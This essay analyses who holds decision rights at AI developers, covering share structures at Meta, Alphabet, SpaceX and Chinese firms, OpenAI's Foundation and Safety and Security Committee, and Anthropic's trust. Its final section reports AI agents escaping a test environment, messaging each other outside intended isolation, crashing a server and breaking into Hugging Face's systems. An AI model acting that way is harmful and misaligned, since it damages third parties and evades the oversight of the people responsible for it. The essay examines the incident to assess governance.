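# Who Controls AI Developers, and Whether That Control Survives Commercial Pressure

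## What are decision rights, and which decisions matter at an AI developer?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and sells access to them. Only a few companies, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), can afford to train the most capable models. At each company, a small group decides what to build, when to release it and whom to sell it to. Some members own shares, while others sit on the board, run the company day to day, or serve as trustees with no financial stake in it.

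Both companies have unusual legal structures, which they present as a way to keep profit from overriding a public purpose. Whether the structures work depends on who has the right to make which decisions, and on whether those people can uphold their decisions when investors, staff or customers object. Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem in ordinary companies for decades, and most of their terms apply here.

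### Proposing, approving, carrying out, monitoring

A decision right is the recognised power to make, approve or veto a given kind of decision. Several people usually take part in the same decision, because a decision has parts. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, list four: proposing a course of action (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring the performance of the people in charge and rewarding them accordingly (monitoring). They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

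They hypothesise that when managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their choices, an organisation does better if it separates management from control. Managers who risk other people's money are more likely to serve their own interests, so someone else should approve the big proposals and check the results. In a small firm where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, it can be cheaper to let them do both, provided they also own the firm and so bear the losses from their own mistakes.

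That second arrangement suggests an economic case for founder control, but the case depends on the owners bearing the losses. An AI developer's worst mistakes could harm people who own none of it. Anthropic made this argument about itself when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who elect some of its directors. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public has no contract with a company and no leverage to bargain over the harm it causes.

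### Who decides what nobody wrote down

Contracts and charters leave some decisions open. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open a residual right of control, and they treat ownership as having that right. In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover another run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

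In a higher-stakes example from Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), a power plant builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter a great deal, but the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine's owner can keep delivering high-ash coal or demand a high price to switch, and the plant has no good alternative supplier. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered the better coal. But if the mine's manager is the only person who can run it, owning the mine gains the plant very little, because she can still hold out for an enormous raise. AI researchers whom a company cannot replace have the same kind of power, which a list of shareholders doesn't show.

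Contracts at an AI developer leave wide gaps, because nobody drafting one today can list what the model after next will be able to do. Anthropic put one of its residual rights in writing in April 2026, when it clarified in its safety policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require a pause. The same freedom lets it continue development wherever the policy does not forbid it.

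### Formal and real authority

The person with the legal right to make a decision often doesn't control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the company's divisions propose.

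Their explanation is information, and a small model shows how it works. A superior with formal authority and her subordinate are choosing a project. She studies the options and finds the one she likes best with probability *E*. He finds the one he likes best with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because overruling him blindly could land her with something worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before she counts the cost of studying, her expected payoff is

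*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

and the subordinate gets his way with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose she is informed a fifth of the time and he is informed nine times in ten. His choice then prevails in 72% of cases and hers in 20%, although she could legally overrule him in every one.

Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when their superior has too much to oversee, when the decision is urgent, and when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. This seems close to the position of a director at an AI company, who usually has another job, relies on tests that the company's own researchers ran, and hears that a competitor is about to launch. More scrutiny also has drawbacks. In the model, subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, and they may also tell her less if her aims differ enough from theirs.

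### Shareholders, directors, officers and trustees

Shareholders own the company. They elect the directors and can remove them. Fama and Jensen note that shareholders generally also keep the right to vote on mergers, new share issues and the choice of auditor. The directors form the board, which oversees the company and appoints the chief executive. Officers are the senior managers, led by the chief executive, and they hire and manage everyone else.

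Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary corporation only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic reasonably concludes that all the main mechanisms of accountability push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests.

A company can change this by issuing more than one class of shares, each with its own votes and its own claim on profits. Anthropic created a class that only its trust may hold, mainly so that the trust can elect and remove directors. A trustee is a person who holds property or powers for the benefit of others or for a stated purpose. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and do not run it. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, they can appoint four of its seven directors.

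OpenAI instead has a nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it can control a business that does. Stokel-Walker reports that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares in OpenAI's commercial company and appoints and removes all of its directors. A 26% stake would normally bring far less control.

Both commercial companies are also public benefit corporations, or PBCs. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic writes that the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, "expressly permits" directors to strike this balance. Stokel-Walker calls it a requirement, which is closer to the statute. The difference is smaller in practice than it looks, because directors have wide latitude over how much weight to give each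 interest. It is also unclear whether a court would ever enforce the balance. Anthropic concedes that PBC status does not make its directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders, which is why it added the trust.

People without any of these positions can still resist a decision by leaving, as when an employee resigns or a customer cancels, or by staying and objecting. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses exit and voice.

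### The decisions that matter most

An AI developer's effect on the world depends most on six kinds of decision: releasing a model, pausing training, changing the safety framework, taking military contracts, raising money, and hiring or dismissing the chief executive.

A pause in training costs money and lets competitors catch up, so it matters what happens if nobody acts. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and then announced new procedures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated monitors alert internal teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately.

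In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) may continue. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the documents, and each should have the power to veto the run. An individual veto is much stronger than a committee vote, since one worried person can stop the run. But these managers all work inside the company, and OpenAI offered the proposals as early guidelines that it expects to revise.

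A developer's safety framework sets out its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for going ahead. Whoever can rewrite it can remove an inconvenient rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lets more people propose changes, from the general counsel to the head of information security. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", wording that does not include a right to approve them.

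Anthropic has often used its power to amend, with eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. The largest change came in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to stop training if a model's abilities got too far ahead of the company's ability to make it safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Other amendments have tightened oversight. Since April 2026, the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk assessments, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

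Military contracts directly raise the question of residual control, because a contract can list permitted uses, but an army will sooner or later want one that is not on the list. The developer can probably refuse if the model runs on the developer's own computers, but refusing is much harder once it has handed over a copy. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy. That policy is about catastrophic risks, so the review does not settle whether the company should work for armed forces at all.

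Companies that raise money tend to give up some control to their investors. Hart explains that a share of future profits may not satisfy an investor, because no contract can rule out every way in which a manager might overpay herself, cling to her job or pursue a strategy the investor dislikes. Votes give the investor some protection against whatever the contract leaves out. Hart cites a study of start-up deals by Kaplan and Strömberg, who found that investors often gain voting or board control if the company does badly, while founders keep or regain it if the company does well. A developer that many investors want to fund can presumably keep more control. Even so, when Anthropic gave its trust the special shares at the close of its third large funding round, it also created a board seat for investors in that round and later ones to fill.

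The board has the power to hire and dismiss the chief executive, and Fama and Jensen regard this as a power that boards always have. It affects all the other decisions, because the chief executive makes or shapes most of them. The gap between formal and real authority has also been most visible in this decision. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving.

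### Following one release from the researchers to the board

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the level of cybersecurity risk the company calls Critical. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Suppose Anthropic had built a comparable model and wanted to sell it.

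Anthropic's in-house experts assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report, which covers the safeguards and the company's reasons for proceeding. Colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise the draft, but none of them can stop the release. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must both approve it and who make the final decision on deployment. Either could in principle refuse, although the officer works for the company that the chief executive runs. They share their decision with the board and the trust only after they have made it. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted version.

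The one exception applies when Anthropic argues that a release is acceptable because its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, and that argument plays "a major role" in the decision. The board and the trust must then both approve the report, so each gains a veto. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, lists this among the policy's additional oversight commitments. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would otherwise co-sign the release, is also responsible for interpreting the policy, and so has a large say in whether the argument played a big enough role to require their approval.

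The process is looser still because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each launch. Between reports, the officer approves the relevant deployment decisions. A significantly more capable model requires its own published analysis, but the policy does not require the same chain of approvals for it.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a stand-in then decides. The table compares the two companies.

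| Right | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the case for release | In-house experts | Safety Advisory Group |
| Approve | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated stand-in |
| Veto | Either approver; the board and the trust only in the exceptional case | Chief executive; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Learn afterwards | The board and the trust in ordinary cases; most staff; the public | The public, through assessments that OpenAI publishes at launch |

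The biggest difference is in the veto row. OpenAI's committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, whereas Anthropic's board has no routine role before a release decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on such questions. Anthropic's directors could still dismiss a chief executive who released a model recklessly, and the trust could replace directors who tolerated it, but by then customers would already be using the model.

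Both companies may also use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous as soon as the company's own staff start using it. Anthropic's policy covers internal use mainly through disclosure. Once the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

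## Who controls the leading AI developers?

The people who approve a model's release answer to whoever can replace them. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder runs the company and controls most of the votes, so he answers mostly to himself. Alphabet's two founders together control a majority of the votes but have someone else run the company. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. In China, founders or senior managers run the main developers, but they need a regulator's clearance before offering a chatbot to the public.

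### How a small stake becomes a majority

When a company has more than one class of shares, the founders typically keep shares with ten votes each and sell one-vote shares to the public. Both kinds usually have the same claim on profits, so the founders can sell most of the company and still control it.

Suppose the founders hold a fraction *s* of all the shares, each of their shares carries *k* votes, and every other share carries one. For each share in the company, the founders then have *ks* votes and everyone else has 1 − *s*. The founders' portion of the vote is

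*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

Suppose the founders own a fraction *s* of the company's shares, and each of their shares carries *k* votes while every other share carries one. They hold a majority of the votes when *ks* is greater than 1 − *s*, which is the same as *s* being greater than 1/(*k* + 1). They need more than 50% of the shares if theirs carry one vote each, but just over one eleventh, or about 9.1%, if theirs carry ten.

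Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own AI models, is a good test of the formula. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, lists 2,196 million one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares as of April 1, 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, controlled almost all of the ten-vote shares and a few of the others, or 13.5% of all shares. The formula gives him 60.9% of the votes, while Meta reports 60.8%. The figures differ slightly because the formula assumes that every share Zuckerberg controls carries ten votes and every other share carries one, which is nearly true.

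On these numbers, Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his shares and still have a majority of the votes. Alternatively, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new one-vote shares, almost half as many as it has now, before he lost that majority. Meta could therefore raise a large amount of money by selling stock while Zuckerberg kept majority control.

Fama and Jensen defended letting the same people make and check decisions on the grounds that those people bear the losses. Zuckerberg bears about 13.5 cents of each dollar Meta loses. Meta's board argues that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. On that reasoning, a founder whom nobody can dismiss could halt a dangerous training run for a year, at huge expense, and keep his job. But he could also refuse to halt it, and the other shareholders could not force him to.

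Shareholders put ten proposals on the ballot for Meta's 2026 meeting, and the board opposed all ten. One was about the two-class share structure. Another asked Meta to publish the votes of each class separately, since Zuckerberg's votes outweigh everyone else's in the combined total. In *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from the investor network PRI, the proposal's supporters argue that separate results would show whether the two groups of shareholders want the same things.

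### Alphabet: two founders who must agree

Alphabet owns Google and, through it, Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. DeepMind was an independent company until Google bought it in 2014. Its leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, control 52.7% of Alphabet's votes. They own less than 11% of the company, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Neither has a majority alone, so if they voted against each other, other shareholders would have the deciding votes. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta doesn't depend on a partner's votes.

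Alphabet also has a third class of shares with no votes, which makes up nearly half of the total. This lets the founders keep control with less than the 9.1% of shares they would otherwise need. Ten-vote shares are 6.9% of Alphabet's shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. The company can keep issuing non-voting shares to pay staff or raise money without reducing the founders' share of the votes.

Supporters of the proposal on PRI's page want Alphabet to phase out unequal voting rights over about seven years, so that each share carries one vote. In June 2026, 31% of shareholder votes were in favour of equal voting. Excluding insiders' votes, support was an estimated 96%.

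Page and Brin sit on the board, but Sundar Pichai is the chief executive and Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the founders have formal authority over everything, while Pichai and Hassabis probably have real authority over most of it.

### SpaceX: a founder whom only he can remove

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, became an AI developer when it acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI had absorbed the social network X in March 2025. Musk already controlled all three companies. xAI had once been a public benefit corporation but gave up that status before SpaceX acquired it.

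According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the prospectus for its June 2026 stock-market listing, Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the share sale. SpaceX's European *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) gives 83.6% because it uses slightly different share counts. The votes come from about 46% of the company's shares, a much larger stake than Zuckerberg's in Meta, so Musk bears far more of the losses from his own mistakes.

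However, that 46% includes 1.3 billion shares that Musk can vote but has not yet earned. *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026) reports, citing a Reuters analysis, that he must first meet performance targets, which include a colony of a million people on Mars. These shares carry about a fifth of all the votes, but Musk doesn't need them for control, since he would have roughly 78% of the votes without them.

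The company's charter protects Musk in a second way. Holders of the ten-vote shares elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five out of eight. Only they can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns 91.6% of those shares. Fund overseers pointed out in a letter described by Fortune (2026) that he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

This protection would last even if Musk lost his majority of the overall vote. Ten-vote shares turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them to an outsider, and SpaceX can issue new ten-vote shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Other people own about 477 million ten-vote shares. If Musk kept slightly more than that, he could sell the rest of his shares, own less than 4% of the company, and still choose five of the eight directors.

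Musk has less control over Tesla, his car company. Even if he met every target in his pay package there, he would have only about 29% of the votes. In October 2026 he said that the boards of Tesla and SpaceX had formed committees to discuss a merger. Mullick reports that Barclays analysts estimated he would own about 37% of the combined company and control 56% of its votes. The companies had not announced a final agreement by early November. A merger on those terms would greatly reduce his share of the votes at SpaceX but give him a majority at Tesla.

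### Developers with no founder majority

Microsoft's shares carry one vote each. Its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each of which has held less than a tenth of the company in recent years. Satya Nadella is both chairman and chief executive but owns a tiny fraction of the shares. The other shareholders could therefore vote out the board that employs him, though they rarely have a reason to try. Of these companies, Microsoft is closest to the separation of ownership and control that Fama and Jensen studied, and in such companies the managers usually have most of the real authority.

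Mistral, the leading French developer, is a private company. Its three founders, former researchers at DeepMind and Meta, still run it. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, bought about 11% of Mistral in September 2025 and got a seat on its strategic committee. France's public investment bank has also invested. Private companies do not have to publish proxy statements, so outsiders cannot check the founders' voting power as easily as they can check Zuckerberg's.

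OpenAI, whose nonprofit parent controls its board, filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Anthropic's listing plan gives its seven founders a jointly held special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

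### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek is the simplest case because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns most of it. He made his money from the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it out of the fund's profits. Chinese company records in early 2025 showed that he held about 84%, so he didn't need shares with extra votes to control it. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is also run by its founder, the computer scientist Yang Zhilin. But it raised a lot of outside money early on, and Alibaba reported a stake of about 36% in 2024. Later investment has probably diluted that stake.

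Alibaba, the e-commerce company behind the Qwen models, gives every share one vote, but a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership keeps control through its exclusive right to nominate a majority of the directors. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can temporarily appoint someone else. Shareholders would need 95% of the votes at a meeting to take away the nomination right.

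Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University and has ordinary one-vote shares, so its founders depend on allies for control. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has shares with extra votes. Hong Kong's rules at the time allowed at most ten votes per share and generally required holders of such shares to own at least 10% of the company at listing. At ten votes per share, owning about 9.1% is enough for a majority of votes, so a founder who met the 10% minimum could control the company. Under the same rules, the extra votes end when the founder dies or leaves the board, whereas Musk can pass his to relatives and trusts.

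The Chinese state's clearest formal power is over release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. In practice this gives the regulator a veto, which no American agency has over American models. The rule covers public services, so it has much less effect on what a developer trains or uses internally.

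The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. At state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them, but private companies have no general duty to do this.

Some of the state's influence comes through investment. City funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in 2025. In 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. People call such a stake a golden share because it can bring a board seat and a say over content despite its small size. That subsidiary does not train Alibaba's models, so the stake is weak evidence about who controls Qwen.

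I put more weight on what officials have done without owning shares. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them a few days earlier. The next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, and no arrangement of share classes would have prevented either action.

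It is much harder to tell how often officials shape particular decisions about AI models. Party branches and regulators do not publish their discussions with companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private, so they publish far less about their governance than listed companies do. Liang attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025, which shows he has access to the country's leader but is poor evidence of who would win if the two disagreed about releasing a model.

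The last column of the table lists only bodies that can block a release, so it excludes regulators that can only fine a company afterwards. A dash means the company is private and publishes no comparable figure.

| Developer | Who controls it | Economic stake | Voting share | Outside veto over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 13.5% | 60.8% | None |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Less than 11% | 52.7% | None |
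| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | About 46%, including unearned shares | 82.4% | None |
| Microsoft | Board and managers | Largest funds each under 10% | Same as stake | None |
| Mistral | Founders, alongside investors | ASML about 11% (2025) | – | None |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints all directors | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders about 10%; trust none | Founders 50.1% on most matters; trust elects most directors | The trust, in exceptional cases |
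| Alibaba | Alibaba Partnership | Minority | Nominates most directors | Internet regulator, for public services in China |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% (2025) | Majority | As for Alibaba |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, alongside investors | Alibaba about 36% (2024) | – | As for Alibaba |
| Zhipu | Founders and allies | Minority | Same as stake | As for Alibaba |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Minority | Raised by extra votes | As for Alibaba |

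### Who the controllers are

Nearly all the people with the most votes are founders with a technical background, and several are among the richest people in the world. Musk's SpaceX shares, including those he had not yet earned, were worth about $820 billion at the expected listing price of $135 a share.

The directors around them are mostly executives and investors. Of the twelve nominees in Meta's proxy statement, four founded and run technology companies: Zuckerberg and the heads of Stripe, Dropbox and DoorDash. The others include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the chief executive of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, and Robert Kimmitt, a lawyer and former ambassador. Dina Powell McCormick, a former White House official, left the board in December 2025 and joined Meta's management, where she helps lead its computing programme.

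Five of SpaceX's eight directors run venture capital or private equity firms. One of them, Antonio Gracias, manages funds that owned about 500 million SpaceX shares when the company went public. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the most varied board of the three, including a Nobel Prize-winning chemist (Frances Arnold), a former president of Stanford University (John Hennessy), a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve (Roger Ferguson) and two of Google's earliest investors.

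Anthropic's trustees come from further outside the technology business. Lichtenberg lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. They are still eminent people from a fairly narrow range of institutions.

Some of these people have ties to more than one of the companies. Donald Harrison, a SpaceX director, is a senior executive at Google, which competes with SpaceX in AI and owns non-voting shares in Anthropic. Ira Ehrenpreis sits on the boards of both SpaceX and Tesla, and two other SpaceX directors used to sit on Tesla's. SpaceX counts Harrison and Ehrenpreis as independent under stock-exchange rules, and Meta counts every director except Zuckerberg as independent. This status depends on a director's ties to the company, such as employment and business dealings, but Meta's independent directors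 still need Zuckerberg's votes to be re-elected every year.

Shareholders elect all thirty directors of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. None of the thirty represents ordinary staff, users, the public, or the writers and artists whose work the models were trained on, and none works mainly on AI safety. Since July 2024, Chinese law has generally required companies with 300 or more employees to include a staff representative on either the board of directors or a separate supervisory board. The rule applies only to companies registered in China, so it does not cover the listed parents of Alibaba and MiniMax, which are registered in the Cayman Islands.

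## How does a nonprofit control OpenAI?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a business in 2019. Since October 28, 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business has been a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI Group trains the models and sells ChatGPT. The stated mission of both is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that surpasses people at many tasks) benefits all of humanity.

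### Control through Class N shares

The Foundation holds special shares called Class N common stock. As long as it keeps them, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove directors, according to a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The memorandum describes the power to appoint directors as "sole" but not the power to remove them, so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors.

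The Class N shares also let the Foundation veto changes that could undo the arrangement. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to rewrite its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. However, the Foundation's board is free to give up the Class N shares.

According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Microsoft got 27% of the company's shares, the Foundation 26%, and staff and other investors about 47%. Microsoft owned slightly more than the Foundation but could not appoint any directors. Its influence came from contracts. Under the October 2025 terms, it had access to OpenAI's models through 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

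The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake became

26% × (852 − 122) / 852 ≈ 22.3%

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, made this calculation and values the stake at about $190 billion. The Foundation can receive more shares if OpenAI's valuation reaches a milestone, but OpenAI has not published how many.

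None of this affects the Foundation's right to choose directors. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the whole board, whereas Mark Zuckerberg would lose his voting majority at Meta if he sold enough shares.

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI gives it a financial reason not to delay an important model. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, presents the stake as an advantage because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds (Taylor, 2025). But a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $19 billion, and in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A long delay could therefore cost it far more than it gives away in a year. Anthropic's trustees don't face this conflict because they have no financial stake.

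### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both offices supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The two offices agreed not to object to the new structure if OpenAI met certain conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions, which closely match California's.

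The most unusual condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance profit against other interests. An OpenAI director who votes to delay a lucrative model for safety reasons therefore has strong legal protection.

It is less clear how much the rule forbids. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue, and the mission is broad enough to support opposite decisions. A director could vote to release a model in the sincere belief that delaying it would let a more careless competitor take the lead. If a director gave that reason but was motivated by revenue, an outsider would find it very hard to prove.

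OpenAI has agreed to publish and follow its Charter, in which it promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI has said little publicly about how it would keep this promise.

The conditions also protect the power of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to require safeguards or halt a release. The Foundation and the company agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The contract is not public, but the committee's remit includes how OpenAI develops models, so this right could extend well beyond releases.

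The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can observe all of its meetings and receives the information its directors get. At least one other Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring.

Most of the company's directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who qualifies. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense.

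### Who decides on a release

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, advises the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his stand-in, who makes the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, management can reject the group's advice, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions and can step in.

The memorandum contains language that supports two readings, one in which the committee must approve a model before release and one in which it can only halt a release. The difference matters a great deal. If the committee can only halt a release, the release goes ahead unless the committee acts in time. Its members are part-time, so the company could release a model just because they were too busy to stop it.

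Written standards would help the committee judge a model, but it lacked them when it probably needed them most. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to update the document before any model reached the Critical level of danger. On September 1, 2026, it gave its model Astra that rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, but it had not yet updated the framework to specify what safeguards a Critical model needs. The version in force dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

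EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes new safety rules that OpenAI announced on November 18. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and again before the public can use it. OpenAI said it had held back several models that needed more work, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

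The extra review before internal use is an improvement, but the announced changes leave the final decision with management rather than the Foundation. Employees can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident to the public, and the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders, handles any disagreement. This gives those leaders a large say in what outsiders learn about the company's failures.

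### Two formal requests for delay

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

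Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has an effect, and it makes the strongest form of Weissman's claim hard to defend. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays barely disrupted its plans. A much better test would be whether the committee could stop a release that management badly wanted.

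### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, but OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious. This table draws on Not For Private Gain's account, which relies on OpenAI's own reports and press investigations.

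| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | AI agents that OpenAI meant to isolate exchanged messages on an improvised board | An OpenAI team noticed as early as May but did not understand the significance |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to an evaluation | The responders advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI fixed the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations three days later |
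| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI had not yet realised that its own models were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation |

Responders and technical teams made the known decisions before the attack. The public evidence doesn't show whether they told Altman, the company's board or the SSC about the earlier escapes. If the information never reached the SSC, the problem would need a very different remedy than if the committee knew and let the tests continue.

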